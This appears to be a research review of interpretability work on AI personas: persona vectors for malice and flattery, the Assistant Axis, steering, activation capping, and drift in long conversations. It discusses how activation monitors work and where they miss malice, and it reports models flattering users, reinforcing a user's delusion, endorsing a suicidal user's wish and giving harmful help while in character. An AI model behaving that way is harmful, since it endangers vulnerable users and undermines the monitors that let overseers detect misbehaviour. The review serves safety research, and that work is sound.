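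In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) trained a crosscoder with 131,072 features on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. A crosscoder works like a sparse autoencoder but learns one set of features for two models. They extracted persona vectors for malice, flattery and making things up from the Llama model, using Chen and colleagues' method. To break these persona vectors into parts, they looked for the features whose directions were most similar to each vector's.

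| | Malice | Flattery | Invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest feature | Torture, sexual violence and sadism (0.354) | Emotional first-person language and narcissism (0.380) | Formal or technical writing (0.259) |
| Second | Manipulation and exploitation (0.305) | Sarcasm and exaggerated claims (0.264) | Corporate or legal language (0.258) |
| Third | Prompts for getting around safety measures (0.268) | Informal blog writing (0.240) | Numbered lists and structured content (0.255) |
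| Fourth | Dramatic, introspective prose (0.267) | Assistant's greetings and offers of help (0.236) | Punctuation in structured data (0.248) |

The highest cosine, 0.380, means the closest feature accounts for about 14 percent of the flattery vector's squared length. Jiralerspong and Bricken conclude that no single feature captures any of the three traits and that each trait combines several. Among 131,072 random directions, the best match would have a cosine of only about 0.08, so the matches in the table are not due to chance. If the ten features closest to the malice vector were orthogonal, they would together account for 73 percent of its squared length. The true share is probably lower, because several of those features have similar descriptions involving violence or manipulation.

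The number of parts also depends on the dictionary. A larger one would probably divide violence into finer features, and a smaller one might merge it with manipulation, so a weak match with every feature doesn't prove that the model represents malice as separate parts. Some of the ten features also look like by-products of the method. One marks the boundaries of dialogue in role-play, as one would expect when the extraction prompts tell a model to play someone evil.

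To check that the parts work together, Jiralerspong and Bricken rebuilt each Llama vector in Qwen from the features that matched it best, then steered Qwen with the result. The rebuilt flattery vector made Qwen gushingly agreeable, and the rebuilt invention vector made it name Nobel laureates who don't exist. Steered toward malice, Llama gave dark, nihilistic answers, while Qwen gave manipulative, predatory ones. These are only a few sample answers without scores, but they suggest that matching combinations of features can produce rather different malicious characters in the two models.

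### Character or style?

The malice and invention vectors have only one feature in common among the ten closest to each, the dramatic-prose feature. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that it might be a general feature for role-play. If so, it would be an example of how role-play can add overlap between any two trait vectors.

The feature has a cosine of 0.267 with the malice vector and 0.201 with the invention vector, so on its own it would contribute only about 0.05 (the product of the two) to the cosine between them. Any larger overlap would have to come from features outside the two lists or from features that overlap with one another.

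Style is a bigger concern for Wang and colleagues' features, because most of the ten concern sarcasm or fiction. Readers are supposed to know that sarcastic bad advice is bad. A model that has learned to give wrong answers may therefore have adopted the genre where such answers usually occur, without representing anyone who means harm. Wang and colleagues excluded some of these cases, since their grader counts openly satirical or absurd answers as incoherent and they resampled incoherent answers. But a sarcastic answer that reads as sincere would still count as malicious.

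Nadaf tested the style explanation by using the same method to build a set of style directions and comparing it with the persona directions. The shared persona core overlapped with the shared style core by 18 percent and with a topic core by 10 percent. Random cores would overlap by about 0.2 percent, so persona and style do have something in common, but most of the persona core is separate.

This is good evidence that tone isn't the whole explanation, because the model read identical words in both conditions. But it doesn't settle the matter. Describing a speaker as reckless also suggests a way of talking, and the model may represent that expected style even when the words don't show it. Also, a style contrast such as formal versus casual might not pick up theatricality or sarcasm, the styles that appeared in the other two studies. Running the same test with a theatrical but kind speaker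 and a plain-spoken malicious one would address both problems.

### Readings that change with the persona

Some evidence indicates that when a model's character changes, the rest of its processing changes more than it would if bad character were a collection of separate habits. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment by Gilg and colleagues (2026), who found a direction that encodes how much a model prefers a task. In the default Assistant, this direction is strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email. When the model takes on an evil persona, the same direction becomes strongly active for phishing.

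According to Beckmann and Butlin, Lampinen and colleagues (2026) found that a direction for whether a claim is true also depends on the persona. The directions stay the same, but what activates them changes with the persona. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a persona may change the model's judgments as well as how it expresses them. That favours a gateway, since one shift would change many preferences together.

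A simpler explanation is that the direction tracks what the current speaker would say is true. It would then behave in just this way, and the model might still represent elsewhere what is actually true. *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) addresses this question by reading truth directions while models play historical figures such as Aristotle, who held that the Sun goes around the Earth. According to *When role playing do models believe what they say*, a forum post on the study, the main comparison is between false statements that people in the figure's era believed and false statements on the same topic that they didn't. Since both kinds are false, any difference in the reading must come from the persona. Even a clear difference would be only a correlation until someone altered the direction and checked whether the answers changed.

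Training can also attach a belief to one persona. The forum post *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on documents claiming that Qwen3 believes some false statement. The model then acted as if it believed the statement only when the prompt told it that it was Qwen3. The effect was weaker for beliefs that would harm the user.

*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* extracted directions for traits such as assertiveness while the model played different characters, and found that each trait's direction changed with the character. The changes were consistent across traits and were accompanied by differences in how well the directions worked for steering and detection. Researchers usually extract a malice direction from a model that starts out as the Assistant, so the direction may become less accurate as the model moves away from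 that persona, which is when a monitor would need it most.

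## What is the Assistant Axis, and how was it found?

A malice direction may become less accurate as a model moves away from the Assistant persona, so it would help to know how far the model has moved. In January 2026, Lu and colleagues proposed measuring this with the Assistant Axis, a direction in a chat model's activations that runs from the average of many played characters to the default Assistant. They computed it for three open models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

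### Playing 275 characters

Lu and colleagues worked with Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, to list 275 roles, including human ones such as gamer and consultant and nonhuman ones such as oracle and hive. Claude then wrote five instructions for each role. For example, one instruction for the programmer role is to have encyclopedic knowledge of programming languages, and another is to be someone who loves debugging.

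Each model answered the same 240 questions in every role, once under each of five instructions, which gave 1,200 answers per role and 330,000 per model. The questions, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work, were meant to draw different answers from different characters. Lu and colleagues collected another 1,200 answers from the default Assistant by asking the same questions with each of four neutral instructions, such as "Respond as yourself", and with no instruction.

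A model told to be a ghost doesn't always comply, so GPT-4.1-mini graded each answer:

- 0 if the model refused to answer
- 1 if it declined the role but offered related help
- 2 if it still called itself an AI but showed some of the character's attributes
- 3 if it played the character fully, for instance by giving itself another name

Lu and colleagues kept the answers graded 2 or 3 and averaged the model's middle-layer activations separately for each role and grade. An average became a role vector if it covered at least ten answers. A role could therefore have two vectors. The robot role, for example, could have one for answers in which the model became a robot and another for answers in which it remained an AI with robotic habits.

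Unlike a trait direction, a role vector is a single average, so it still contains whatever all the model's answers have in common. Lu and colleagues removed that common part by subtracting the mean of all the role vectors from each one, then ran principal component analysis on the results.

### From ghosts to consultants

The first component runs from fantastical or unconventional characters to careful professionals. These roles lie closest to its two ends:

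| Model | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | bohemian, wanderer, trickster, exile, actor | evaluator, examiner, reviewer, analyst, consultant |
| Llama 3.3 70B | ghost, hermit, wraith, leviathan, bard | interpreter, tutor, evaluator, reviewer, consultant |
| Gemma 2 27B | bohemian, bard | engineer |

The Gemma row is short because the paper prints two different lists for the chat model, and only these three roles are in both.

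Activations from different models can't be compared directly, so Lu and colleagues computed the cosine between each of a model's role vectors and its first component, then correlated these cosines across models. The correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models. The shared instructions, questions and judge may have produced some of this agreement, but the later components came from the same set-up and their correlations were lower.

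Lu and colleagues then located the default Assistant on this map. They had left its answers out of the principal component analysis, so nothing forced it to lie at the end of any component. For each of the first ten components, they set the lowest role projection to 0 and the highest to 1. On the first component, the default Assistant was only 0.03 from the end where the evaluators and consultants lie. On the other nine, it was between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end, where 0.50 is the middle.

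The judge's grades could explain part of this result. The analysis used 448 role vectors for Gemma, 463 for Qwen and 377 for Llama. Each of the 275 roles can supply only one fully played vector, so at least 173, 188 and 102 of these vectors, respectively, came from answers in which the model still called itself an AI. Those vectors probably lie closer to the default, so the first component may partly reflect the judge's split between answers in which the model kept its AI identity and answers in which it dropped it. Repeating the analysis with only the fully played roles would show how much of the component remains.

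### Defining the axis

The first component led Lu and colleagues to a simpler construction. At every layer, they took the average activation of the default answers and subtracted the average of the fully played role vectors:

axis = a − (1/N) Σ r

Here a is the average default activation, r is a fully played role vector, and the sum runs over all N of these vectors. Suppose the toy model with three numbers per token had these invented activations:

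| | Activation | Projection on the axis |
|---|---|---|
| Default Assistant | (1, 2, 1) | 1 |
| Consultant | (1, 1, 1) | 0.33 |
| Pirate | (3, 0, -1) | -2.33 |
| Ghost | (5, -1, 0) | -4 |

The three roles average (3, 0, 0), so the axis is (1, 2, 1) − (3, 0, 0) = (-2, 2, 1), which has length 3. The default's projection is 1 and the average role's is -2, so the gap between them equals the length of the axis. The default will always have a higher projection than the average role, because the axis by definition points from the average role to the default. The default's position on the first component is better evidence that the Assistant is special, because the default wasn't used to define that component.

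The axis and the first component have a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model and above 0.60 at every layer. That is far above chance, but at 0.71 they share only about half their variance. Principal component analysis finds how the roles differ from one another, whereas the axis also includes anything that separates the default from all the roles equally, such as whether the prompt tells the model to play a character.

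Lu and colleagues recommend the axis over the first component because the first component may mean something else in another model. In Llama 3.1 70B, for example, it did not clearly separate Assistant-like roles from the others, and the default Assistant did not lie at one end. In the three main models, steering along either direction had similar effects. But when they used each direction to stop a model from drifting, the axis reduced harmful answers more.

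Other descriptions often equate the Assistant Axis with the leading principal component. Anthropic, which employs some of the researchers, does so in its summary, as does G. (2026) in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*. The abstract of the January paper used similar wording, but Lu and colleagues dropped it from the abstract of the version for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. The new abstract describes the axis as a direction in activation space, a description that also covers the Llama 3.1 case.

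The axis can be reproduced from a small sample of the roles. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt it in Qwen 3 32B from 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions, chosen at random. Their axis had a cosine of 0.964 with the published one, about the same as the 0.969 between two of their own independent runs. Because those roles came from the original list, the result doesn't show what a different list would have produced. When they instead used Chen and colleagues' method to contrast the Assistant with five roles from the far end of the axis, the cosine with the published axis was 0.831.

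To interpret the axis, Lu and colleagues compared it with their 240 trait vectors. In Qwen, the traits towards the Assistant end included transparent, grounded and flexible, and those towards the other end included enigmatic, subversive and dramatic. Yoo and colleagues used the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a direction makes a model more likely to write. In 26 of the 31 languages they studied, the best match for the axis was "recommendations" or "policies", while Chinese literary terms dominated the opposite end. Most of these traits and words describe a way of speaking more than a moral character. A dramatic or enigmatic character needn't be malicious, though a subversive one might be.

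### Steering away from the Assistant

To test whether the axis controls a model's character, Lu and colleagues added it to the activations at a middle layer, at every token. They scaled it by the average length of an activation at that layer.

The first experiment tested how easily a model stops identifying as an AI. The researchers chose 50 roles near the Assistant end, such as debugger, lawyer and researcher, because unsteered models typically play these while still identifying as an AI. They combined four new instructions for each role with five questions, including "Who are you?" and "Are you role-playing?". DeepSeek-V3 then classified each answer as coming from the Assistant, a human character, a nonhuman character with a name such as AccountBot, or a mystical voice.

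Steering away from the Assistant made all three models more likely to adopt another identity, but they adopted different ones:

| Model | Steering away | Steering far away |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Most likely to leave the Assistant, with human and nonhuman identities about equally common | Mystical, theatrical prose |
| Gemma 2 27B | Mostly nonhuman identities | Mystical, theatrical prose |
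| Qwen 3 32B | Most likely to adopt a human identity, with invented experiences | Human identities, shifting towards mystical ones |

When the researchers asked Qwen its name while it was playing a debugger, it normally replied that it was Qwen, a language model. With some steering, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with more than a decade of experience. With more steering, it said it was C-17, a coder who prays to the god of the code. Gemma, playing a statistician, wrote about whether language models could taste "the bitter tang of a Type II error".

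The models also behaved differently without steering. Llama often took on a human identity even when unsteered. When it played a planner, it already called itself Ethan Thompson, and steering changed the name to Ka'zion. Its high rate of non-Assistant identities may therefore be partly due to its unsteered behavior.

Anthropic suggests that the mystical style may be what "average role-playing" looks like at its extreme. This fits how the axis is built, since averaging hundreds of characters cancels most of what is specific to a pirate or a lawyer and leaves what they share, which may be little more than a tendency to perform. Strong steering would then make a model perform without giving it a specific character to play. It is also possible that steering very strongly in any direction produces text that reads as mystical. Steering with a random vector of the same length would test that.

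The loss of the AI identity partly follows from how the axis was built. The axis contrasts the default with answers that the judge graded as fully in character, and those answers mostly don't mention being an AI, so steering towards them should make a model mention it less. The experiment adds causal evidence that steering has this effect on roles that the models would otherwise play as an AI.

### Steering towards the Assistant

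The second experiment measured how often the models gave harmful answers. Lu and colleagues used 1,100 prompts from an existing dataset, covering 44 categories of harm. Each prompt gives the model a character likely to go along with a harmful request. Without steering, the models gave harmful answers to between 65.3 and 88.5 percent of the prompts, compared with between 0.5 and 4.5 percent when they received the requests without the characters. The judge's labels agreed with a human's in 91.6 percent of 200 cases.

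Steering towards the Assistant significantly reduced the rate of harmful answers. Refusals rose slightly in some models, but the steered models usually still discussed the subject and gave a harmless answer. In one example, Llama stopped recommending property damage against a business and recommended boycotts and reports to regulators instead. Steering away from the Assistant slightly raised the rate of harmful answers, and at high strengths the text deteriorated.

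Yoo and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen 3 32B. They used a single prompt that gives the model an amoral character, followed by 315 unsafe requests in each of nine languages. Without steering, the model gave clear and useful help with 51.1 percent of the requests. The share fell to 22.9 percent when they steered the model towards the Assistant and rose to 57.7 percent when they steered it away.

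### Distance from the default, or goodness?

These results don't necessarily mean that the axis runs from good character to bad, because steering had very uneven effects in the two directions. In Qwen, steering towards the Assistant cut the rate of harmful help by 28 percentage points, while steering away raised it by less than 7, even though nearly half of the requests had not drawn harmful help before steering. If the far end were malicious, steering towards it should have raised the rate more. The harm more likely came from the character in the prompt. Steering towards the Assistant weakened that character, and steering away let the model play it a little more fully. The comparison is imperfect because steering towards the Assistant was stronger (0.75, compared with 0.50).

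The Assistant end of the axis is defined by the model's default activation, whether or not that default is helpful or good. The default differs between models. The trait vectors closest to it included calm and methodical in Gemma, pensive and educational in Qwen, and diplomatic and patient in Llama. If someone fine-tuned a model until its default became malicious and then recomputed the axis, the "Assistant" end would be the malicious one. Lu and colleagues found that angel and demon lie about equally far from the Assistant, so distance alone can't distinguish a good character from a bad one.

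A model could also become malicious without moving along the axis. In the toy model, the malice direction (2, 1, 2) is at right angles to the axis (-2, 2, 1). Adding it to the default activation gives (3, 3, 3), whose projection on the axis is still 1. Real directions are not exactly at right angles, but Nadaf's experiments on removing persona directions also suggested that malice is more than a departure from the Assistant.

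Some evidence supports treating the default Assistant as a natural reference point. G. had Llama 3.1 70B write one-sentence summaries of news articles as 22 characters, then asked the default Assistant whether it had written each one. The probability it gave ranged from 0.89 for a librarian's summaries to 0.05 for a pirate's, and tended to be lower the further a character's activations lay from the default (correlation -0.88). When other characters judged the summaries, their distance from the writer predicted their answers much less well (average correlation -0.26).

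G. found a better predictor for the characters furthest from the default, such as the pirate and the dragon. These characters tended to claim a text if it was more predictable to them than to the Assistant. G. then tried each of the 22 characters as the standard of comparison in place of the Assistant. For seven of the eight most distinctive characters, the Assistant was among the three best standards.

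In this same model, the first component didn't pick out the Assistant, so the default can be a special reference point even when the roles don't vary mainly by how much they resemble it. G. measured distance in every direction, mainly at an early layer, so the result doesn't show that a single axis captures the difference between the default and other characters.

### What a position on the axis leaves out

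In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied which features change when a model stops speaking as the Assistant. They applied sparse autoencoders to Gemma 3 4B as it answered emotional messages in its default persona and as four characters: a janitor at a CD store, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog. They also had the model write stories.

The four characters kept many of the Assistant's features. One, which makes the model validate the user's emotions, was active in at least 99.5 percent of samples from the Assistant and from each character. Role-play added a character's tone and subject matter, along with features for what Danilov and colleagues call Immersive Simulation Mode. One immersion feature was active in 7.7 percent of the Assistant's samples but in over 90 percent of each character's. Adding the immersion features made the writing more literary,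 and subtracting them made the model sound like the Assistant trying to play a part.

They also built a direction from the Assistant to their four characters, modelled on the Assistant Axis, and measured the model's position along it. Adding the immersion features moved the model towards the characters, and subtracting them moved it back. So the axis may largely measure whether a model is immersed in a performance, which would explain why strong steering away from the Assistant produces theatrical prose.

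Their results also show that a character can be close to the Assistant in one way and far from it in another, which a single position on an axis can't represent. The English teacher was the most similar to the Assistant in tone and subject matter, and the robot was the least similar at the deepest layer they studied. But the features for the Assistant's traits and identity were most active in the robot. The evidence comes from a small model and only four characters, although Danilov and colleagues confirmed their main findings in Llama 3.1 8B.

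The default also depends on the language. Yoo and colleagues translated the instructions and questions and rebuilt the axis in 31 languages. The cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish and averaged 0.743. Two independent Swahili runs agreed at 0.886, so correcting for noise would raise the Swahili figure only to about 0.41. GPT-5.6 Sol did the translations and no person checked them, so poor translation may account for some of the difference.

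Chinese was an exception, with an axis that had a cosine of only 0.62 with the English one, even though Qwen comes from a Chinese company and has probably seen a lot of Chinese text. The Chinese axis was also the longest of the 31, so the default Assistant and the played characters were furthest apart in Chinese. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese Assistant may be defined partly by following rules, which fits the appearance of the word "adherence" at the Assistant end of the axis.

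Yoo and colleagues projected the default answers in each language onto the English axis, and all 30 other languages lay further from the Assistant end than English did. The distance tended to be greater for languages with fewer web pages. These answers involved no role-play, so the language alone can cause a low reading. Yoo and colleagues instead suggest that the model is closer to role-playing in languages with low readings, since harmful prompts succeed more often in them. Under either explanation, the English axis works fairly well for steering in other languages. When they steered away from the Assistant, using a language's own axis instead of the English one raised the rate of harmful help by only 2.1 percentage points on average.

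### Which models, and why a straight line?

Lu and colleagues did not study frontier models or models that reason at length before answering, and they switched off Qwen's reasoning mode. Their three models are also dense, so they use all their weights for every token, whereas a mixture-of-experts model uses only some. The experiments on autonomy and deference described earlier show that steering can change a mixture-of-experts model, but they did not involve the Assistant Axis. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports that 23 frontier models, some with reasoning and some without, drifted from the Assistant persona to widely varying degrees in long coding sessions. Its scores measure behaviour, so they don't show whether those models have a similar axis.

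The list of roles is another limitation. Lu and colleagues expect that it misses some kinds of character, and a different list would change the average role and therefore the direction of the axis. They also note that instructions don't always elicit a role well.

They also think it is probably wrong to represent the Assistant as a straight line. Part of the persona may be represented nonlinearly, or exist in the weights without appearing in the activations. Even if the representation is linear, one axis covers only one way of leaving the default. On nine of the first ten components, characters fall on both sides of the default, and a model could move towards either side without changing its position on the first component.

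## What does a model's position on the Assistant Axis predict?

Persona drift is a chat model's movement away from its default Assistant persona during a conversation. Researchers can track it turn by turn by projecting each answer's activations onto the Assistant Axis. The projection falls as the model moves towards the average role-played character. Anthropic suggests monitoring the projection to detect when drift begins. How useful that would be depends on what makes the projection fall and how the model behaves afterwards.

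### Four kinds of conversation

Lu and colleagues had one language model play the user while Gemma, Qwen or Llama answered without special instructions. The conversations covered coding help, writing help, therapy-like talk, and philosophical discussion about AI. For each kind, the researchers wrote five user characters, and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, generated 20 topics per character. That gave 100 conversations of each kind, each up to 15 turns long. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 took turns playing the user so that the results wouldn't depend on one model's habits.

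In the coding and writing conversations, the models drifted slightly but stayed within the Assistant's normal range. In the therapy and philosophy conversations, they ended up much further from the Assistant. All three models showed this pattern with all three simulated users, and none of the users was trying to break the model's rules.

Some conversations that drifted also went badly. In one, a simulated user insisted that Qwen was more than a pattern matcher. Qwen hedged at first, but by the time the user mentioned that relatives were worried, it was telling the user, "You're not losing touch with reality." In another, Llama grew close to a user in distress and eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind, missing clear signs of suicidal thoughts. In both conversations, the projection fell over time.

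People checked that the simulated conversations read naturally, but Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the conversations may not be fully realistic. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines similar real conversations from 19 people whose delusions had grown while they talked to a chatbot. All 19 treated the chatbot as a person and received messages in which it misrepresented its sentience or abilities, and 15 expressed romantic interest in it. Such conversations therefore do happen outside the laboratory, but the study can't show how often, because it chose people who had been through them. The logs also contain no activations.

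### The latest message

To find out what moves a model along the axis, Lu and colleagues used a small language model to convert each user message into a vector that summarises its meaning. They then fitted a regression to predict the position of the model's next answer from these vectors, using 15,000 messages for each model. The messages explained 53 to 77 percent of the variance in position, but only about 10 percent of the variance in the change from the previous answer.

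The researchers also grouped similar messages and looked at the groups followed by the lowest and highest positions:

| Followed by answers far from the Assistant | Followed by answers close to the Assistant |
|---|---|
| Pressing the model to reflect on its own processes | Tasks with a clear end, such as writing a checklist |
| Demanding to know what its experience feels like | Technical questions |
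| Asking for writing in a particular author's voice | Editing and refining a text |
| Disclosing emotional vulnerability | Practical how-to questions |

A user's messages predict the model's position on the Assistant Axis better than they predict the change in its position. This suggests that the position is mostly a response to the user's latest message, rather than the sum of small shifts caused by earlier ones. If so, a model drifts during a therapy-like conversation largely because the user's messages become more personal.

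Part of the gap between the two figures comes from how the change is calculated. The change is the new position minus the old one, and the latest message tells us little about the old one. If successive messages were unrelated, a message that explained 53 to 77 percent of the variance in position would explain half as much of the variance in the change, or roughly 27 to 38 percent. The measured figure is even lower, probably because neighbouring messages in a conversation are similar, so the model's position changes little and the remaining changes are mostly noise.

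The high figures for position also call for some caution, because the regression pools all four kinds of conversation and could do fairly well just by distinguishing coding questions from personal confessions. And as Lu and colleagues point out, a user's latest message depends on everything said before it, so the regression can't fully separate the effect of the message from that of the history.

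In one of their case studies, a prompt told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and its projection dropped as it began to give unethical advice. Questions about the character's background lowered the projection further, but questions about how a hobby trader should do research raised it, eventually back into the Assistant's range. When the user then asked how to obtain a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions.

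A monitor based on the Assistant Axis would describe the current answer well but might give little warning of the next one, since a single message can move the model far along the axis.

### Angels and demons

Lu and colleagues also tested whether a model's position on the axis in one turn predicts harmful answers in the next. In the first turn, they told the model to play one of the 275 roles and asked it an unrelated question. Combining the roles with ten such questions gave 2,750 openings. In the second turn, they asked a harmful question, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. They followed every opening with each of 440 harmful questions, which gave about 1.2 million answers per model, and used a judge to count the harmful ones.

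The further the first answer was from the Assistant, the more often the second answer was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52 depending on the model. Squaring these correlations shows that position accounted for 15 to 27 percent of the variation in harm between openings. Much of the rest depended on which character the model was playing. For example, the demon gave harmful answers more often than the angel, though the two are about equally far from the Assistant.

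A low position therefore shows that the model has left its default character, but not which character it has adopted. A high position is more informative, because openings near the Assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers. A low reading would be a reason to check other directions, such as malice, before concluding that anything is wrong, since a model helping a novelist by writing in a ghost's voice would also score low.

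The correlation doesn't show that distance from the Assistant causes harmful answers. The instruction to play a demon was still in the conversation when the harmful question was asked, so it could have produced both the low projection and the harmful answer. The steering experiments are better evidence of causation, since pushing models towards the Assistant did reduce harmful answers. The correlational experiment also counted only answers to harmful requests, so it would not have detected a model that stayed close to the Assistant end and still flattered the user or invented a reference.

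### Activation capping

Ordinary steering adds the same push to every activation, including those of a model that is already behaving as the Assistant. Lu and colleagues' alternative, activation capping, intervenes only when the projection falls below a chosen floor:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h on the axis, and τ is the floor. Suppose the floor is 5. If the projection is 2, the minimum of 2 − 5 and 0 is −3, so the formula adds 3v and the projection rises to 5. If the projection is 7, the minimum of 7 − 5 and 0 is 0, so the activation does not change.

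Capping changes an activation only along the axis. In the toy model with three numbers per token, the ghost's activation was (5, −1, 0), with a projection of −4 on the axis. A floor of 0 would change the activation to about (2.33, 1.67, 1.33), but its projection on the malice direction, which is at right angles to the axis in that example, would stay at 3. If a real model's malice lay largely off the axis, capping would leave that part unchanged.

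Lu and colleagues chose the method's settings by trial. For the floor, they tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the projections of 912,000 answers from their earlier mapping work. The 25th gave the best compromise between reducing harm and preserving ability. They report that the average default answer also lies at about this percentile. This is odd because the axis points towards the default, so one would expect the default to lie near the top of the range. Either they counted percentiles from the Assistant end, or most of the 912,000 answers lay further along the axis than the default did. Anyone reproducing the method would need to know which, because one floor would be much stricter than the other.

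Capping helped only when applied to several neighbouring layers at once. The best ranges were layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80. Lu and colleagues report capping results for these two models but not for Gemma.

With these settings, the rate of harmful answers to the 1,100 prompts that assign a harmful character fell by nearly 60 percent. The researchers checked whether capping damaged the models' abilities using IFEval (following instructions), MMLU Pro (general knowledge), GSM8k (arithmetic word problems) and EQ-Bench (emotional intelligence). They included EQ-Bench because they suspected that capping might weaken a model's social skills. Capping did not reduce performance, and some settings slightly improved it.

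The 60 percent reduction is a best case, because the researchers chose the capping settings based on their results on these same tests. Even with that reduction, roughly 26 to 35 percent of the prompts would still draw harmful answers, compared with at most 4.5 percent when the prompt assigns no character. Returning the model to its usual place on the axis therefore removes much of a character's influence, but far from all of it.

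Lu and colleagues then replayed their troubling conversations with capping. Qwen still played the information broker but refused the requests or suggested legal alternatives. It discussed AI consciousness without reinforcing the user's delusion, and Llama recognised the signs of a crisis. These replays are weaker evidence than the benchmark scores because the user's messages were fixed in advance, and a real user would have replied differently to calmer answers.

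### Drift in long coding sessions

Lu and colleagues found that models were most stable when helping with code, but *ContextEcho* found drift in that setting. It uses 57 real sessions, most of them programming, that 29 people donated from Claude Code and Codex CLI, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. In such sessions, a model reads files, runs tools and edits code, sometimes for thousands of steps.

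The benchmark copies the session's history at some point, adds one unrelated question, records the answer and discards the copy, so the question can't affect the session. The main questions are personal ones about coding, such as which programming language the model likes best and whether it ever tires of fixing bugs. A judge scores each answer from 0 to 3, where 3 is fully Assistant-like. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, typically scored 3 when it disclaimed any preferences and 0 when it said it preferred Python because "the feedback loop is instant". The drift is the difference between this score and the score after an equal length of filler text.

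In one long session, 17 of 23 models drifted by at least 0.30 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 drifted by 0.83, while Claude Opus 4.1 hardly drifted. Of the two open models that both studies tested, Llama 3.3 70B showed no drift, but Qwen 3 32B drifted in all 57 sessions, by an average of 0.47 points. Among models tested in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 by almost nothing.

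Session length is a poor explanation for the disagreement with Lu and colleagues, because the drift appears early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had drifted after one step, and two other Claude models had drifted within 25 steps. Across all sessions, drift declined slightly with time. It also did not reset when the coding agent summarized its history to save space.

A better explanation is that the two studies measured different things. Lu and colleagues recorded activations while the models were answering coding requests, which keep a model close to the Assistant. *ContextEcho* asked a personal question after the coding, and questions about a model's own feelings are among those that move it away from the Assistant. The same question drew different answers after real work than after filler, so a history of real work may move the model further. If so, its position depends on the conversation's history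 as well as the latest message.

The drift in *ContextEcho* was also fairly mild. The models still described themselves as AIs, and the change was mainly in their willingness to express preferences. The problems it measured were practical, such as ignoring an instruction to output a single command with no introduction. It did not test whether the models became more willing to help with harmful requests.

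Its figures have other weaknesses. All 23 models in the main comparison read a session that Claude had written, so most of them may have drifted partly because they were imitating another model's style. The measured drift also depends on the judge. When five judges scored Claude Sonnet 5, their average estimates ranged from −0.12 to 0.17, so it is unclear whether that model drifted at all. The judges did agree that Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 drifted more than Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8.

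In one experiment, *ContextEcho* steered Qwen 3 32B back towards the Assistant after a coding session, using the axis that Lu and colleagues had published. The projection recovered as the steering grew stronger, but the judge's score fell by 0.24 points. So a model can return to its usual position on the axis and still answer personal questions in the drifted way. The experiment steered at a single layer, whereas capping needed several, and it didn't check whether the steered text remained fluent. Capping Qwen at layers 46 to 53 after a coding session would be a fairer test.

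A short reminder that the model was an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences, which included an example of a terse answer, worked much better than steering. It raised scores to near the maximum in almost all the models. But the reminder comes close to dictating the answers that the judge rewards, and some of its benefit comes from any brief, orderly interruption. In Claude Sonnet 5, an exchange of the same form about unrelated matters raised the average score from 1.54 to about 2, while the reminder raised it to 2.91.

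### Where conversations settle

A model can also drift back towards its usual manner. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) tested three chat models over 100 turns after instructing them to be sarcastic or cold. The sarcastic characters became less hostile, especially in the DeepSeek and GPT models, and the cold ones became warmer and more humanlike. An assigned character, like the default one, seems to weaken over a long conversation.

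An attractor is a state that a system tends to reach from many starting points. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) looked for attractors by having models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They converted the text of each answer into a vector and subtracted the average vector for the topic, so that the result reflected the answer's manner more than its subject.

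When a model debated a copy of itself, its answers began in a region shared by all the models and ended in a region specific to that model. The distance between these end regions was greater than the typical spread within each. The models also reached these end regions when they had no side to defend, and when the researchers repeated some of the debates.

Pairing different models moved them towards each other, but by unequal amounts. Ko and Geiping measured how far each model moved from its own end point (0) towards its partner's (1). On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 moved 0.27 of the way and GPT-4.1 nano moved 0.67. Conversational habits also spread between partners. Claude Haiku's partners commented more on the conversation itself, and the partners of GPT-4o mini, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini Flash Lite became more flattering.

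The models also moved sideways, off the line between the two end points, by about 0.8 times the line's length. So even in this simpler setting, one number per conversation would miss much of the movement. Some of the sideways movement is probably ordinary variation, since two answers to the same question rarely have identical vectors. Because Ko and Geiping analysed text, their end regions have no known position on the Assistant Axis.

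What Anthropic called the "spiritual bliss" attractor seems the behavior most likely to be linked to the axis. According to Ko and Geiping, more than 90 percent of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to messages mostly of symbols. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) had a judge divide such conversations into six stages and counted the last two, spiritual convergence and symbolic compression, as the attractor. Four models reached it before the halfway point and never left: Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

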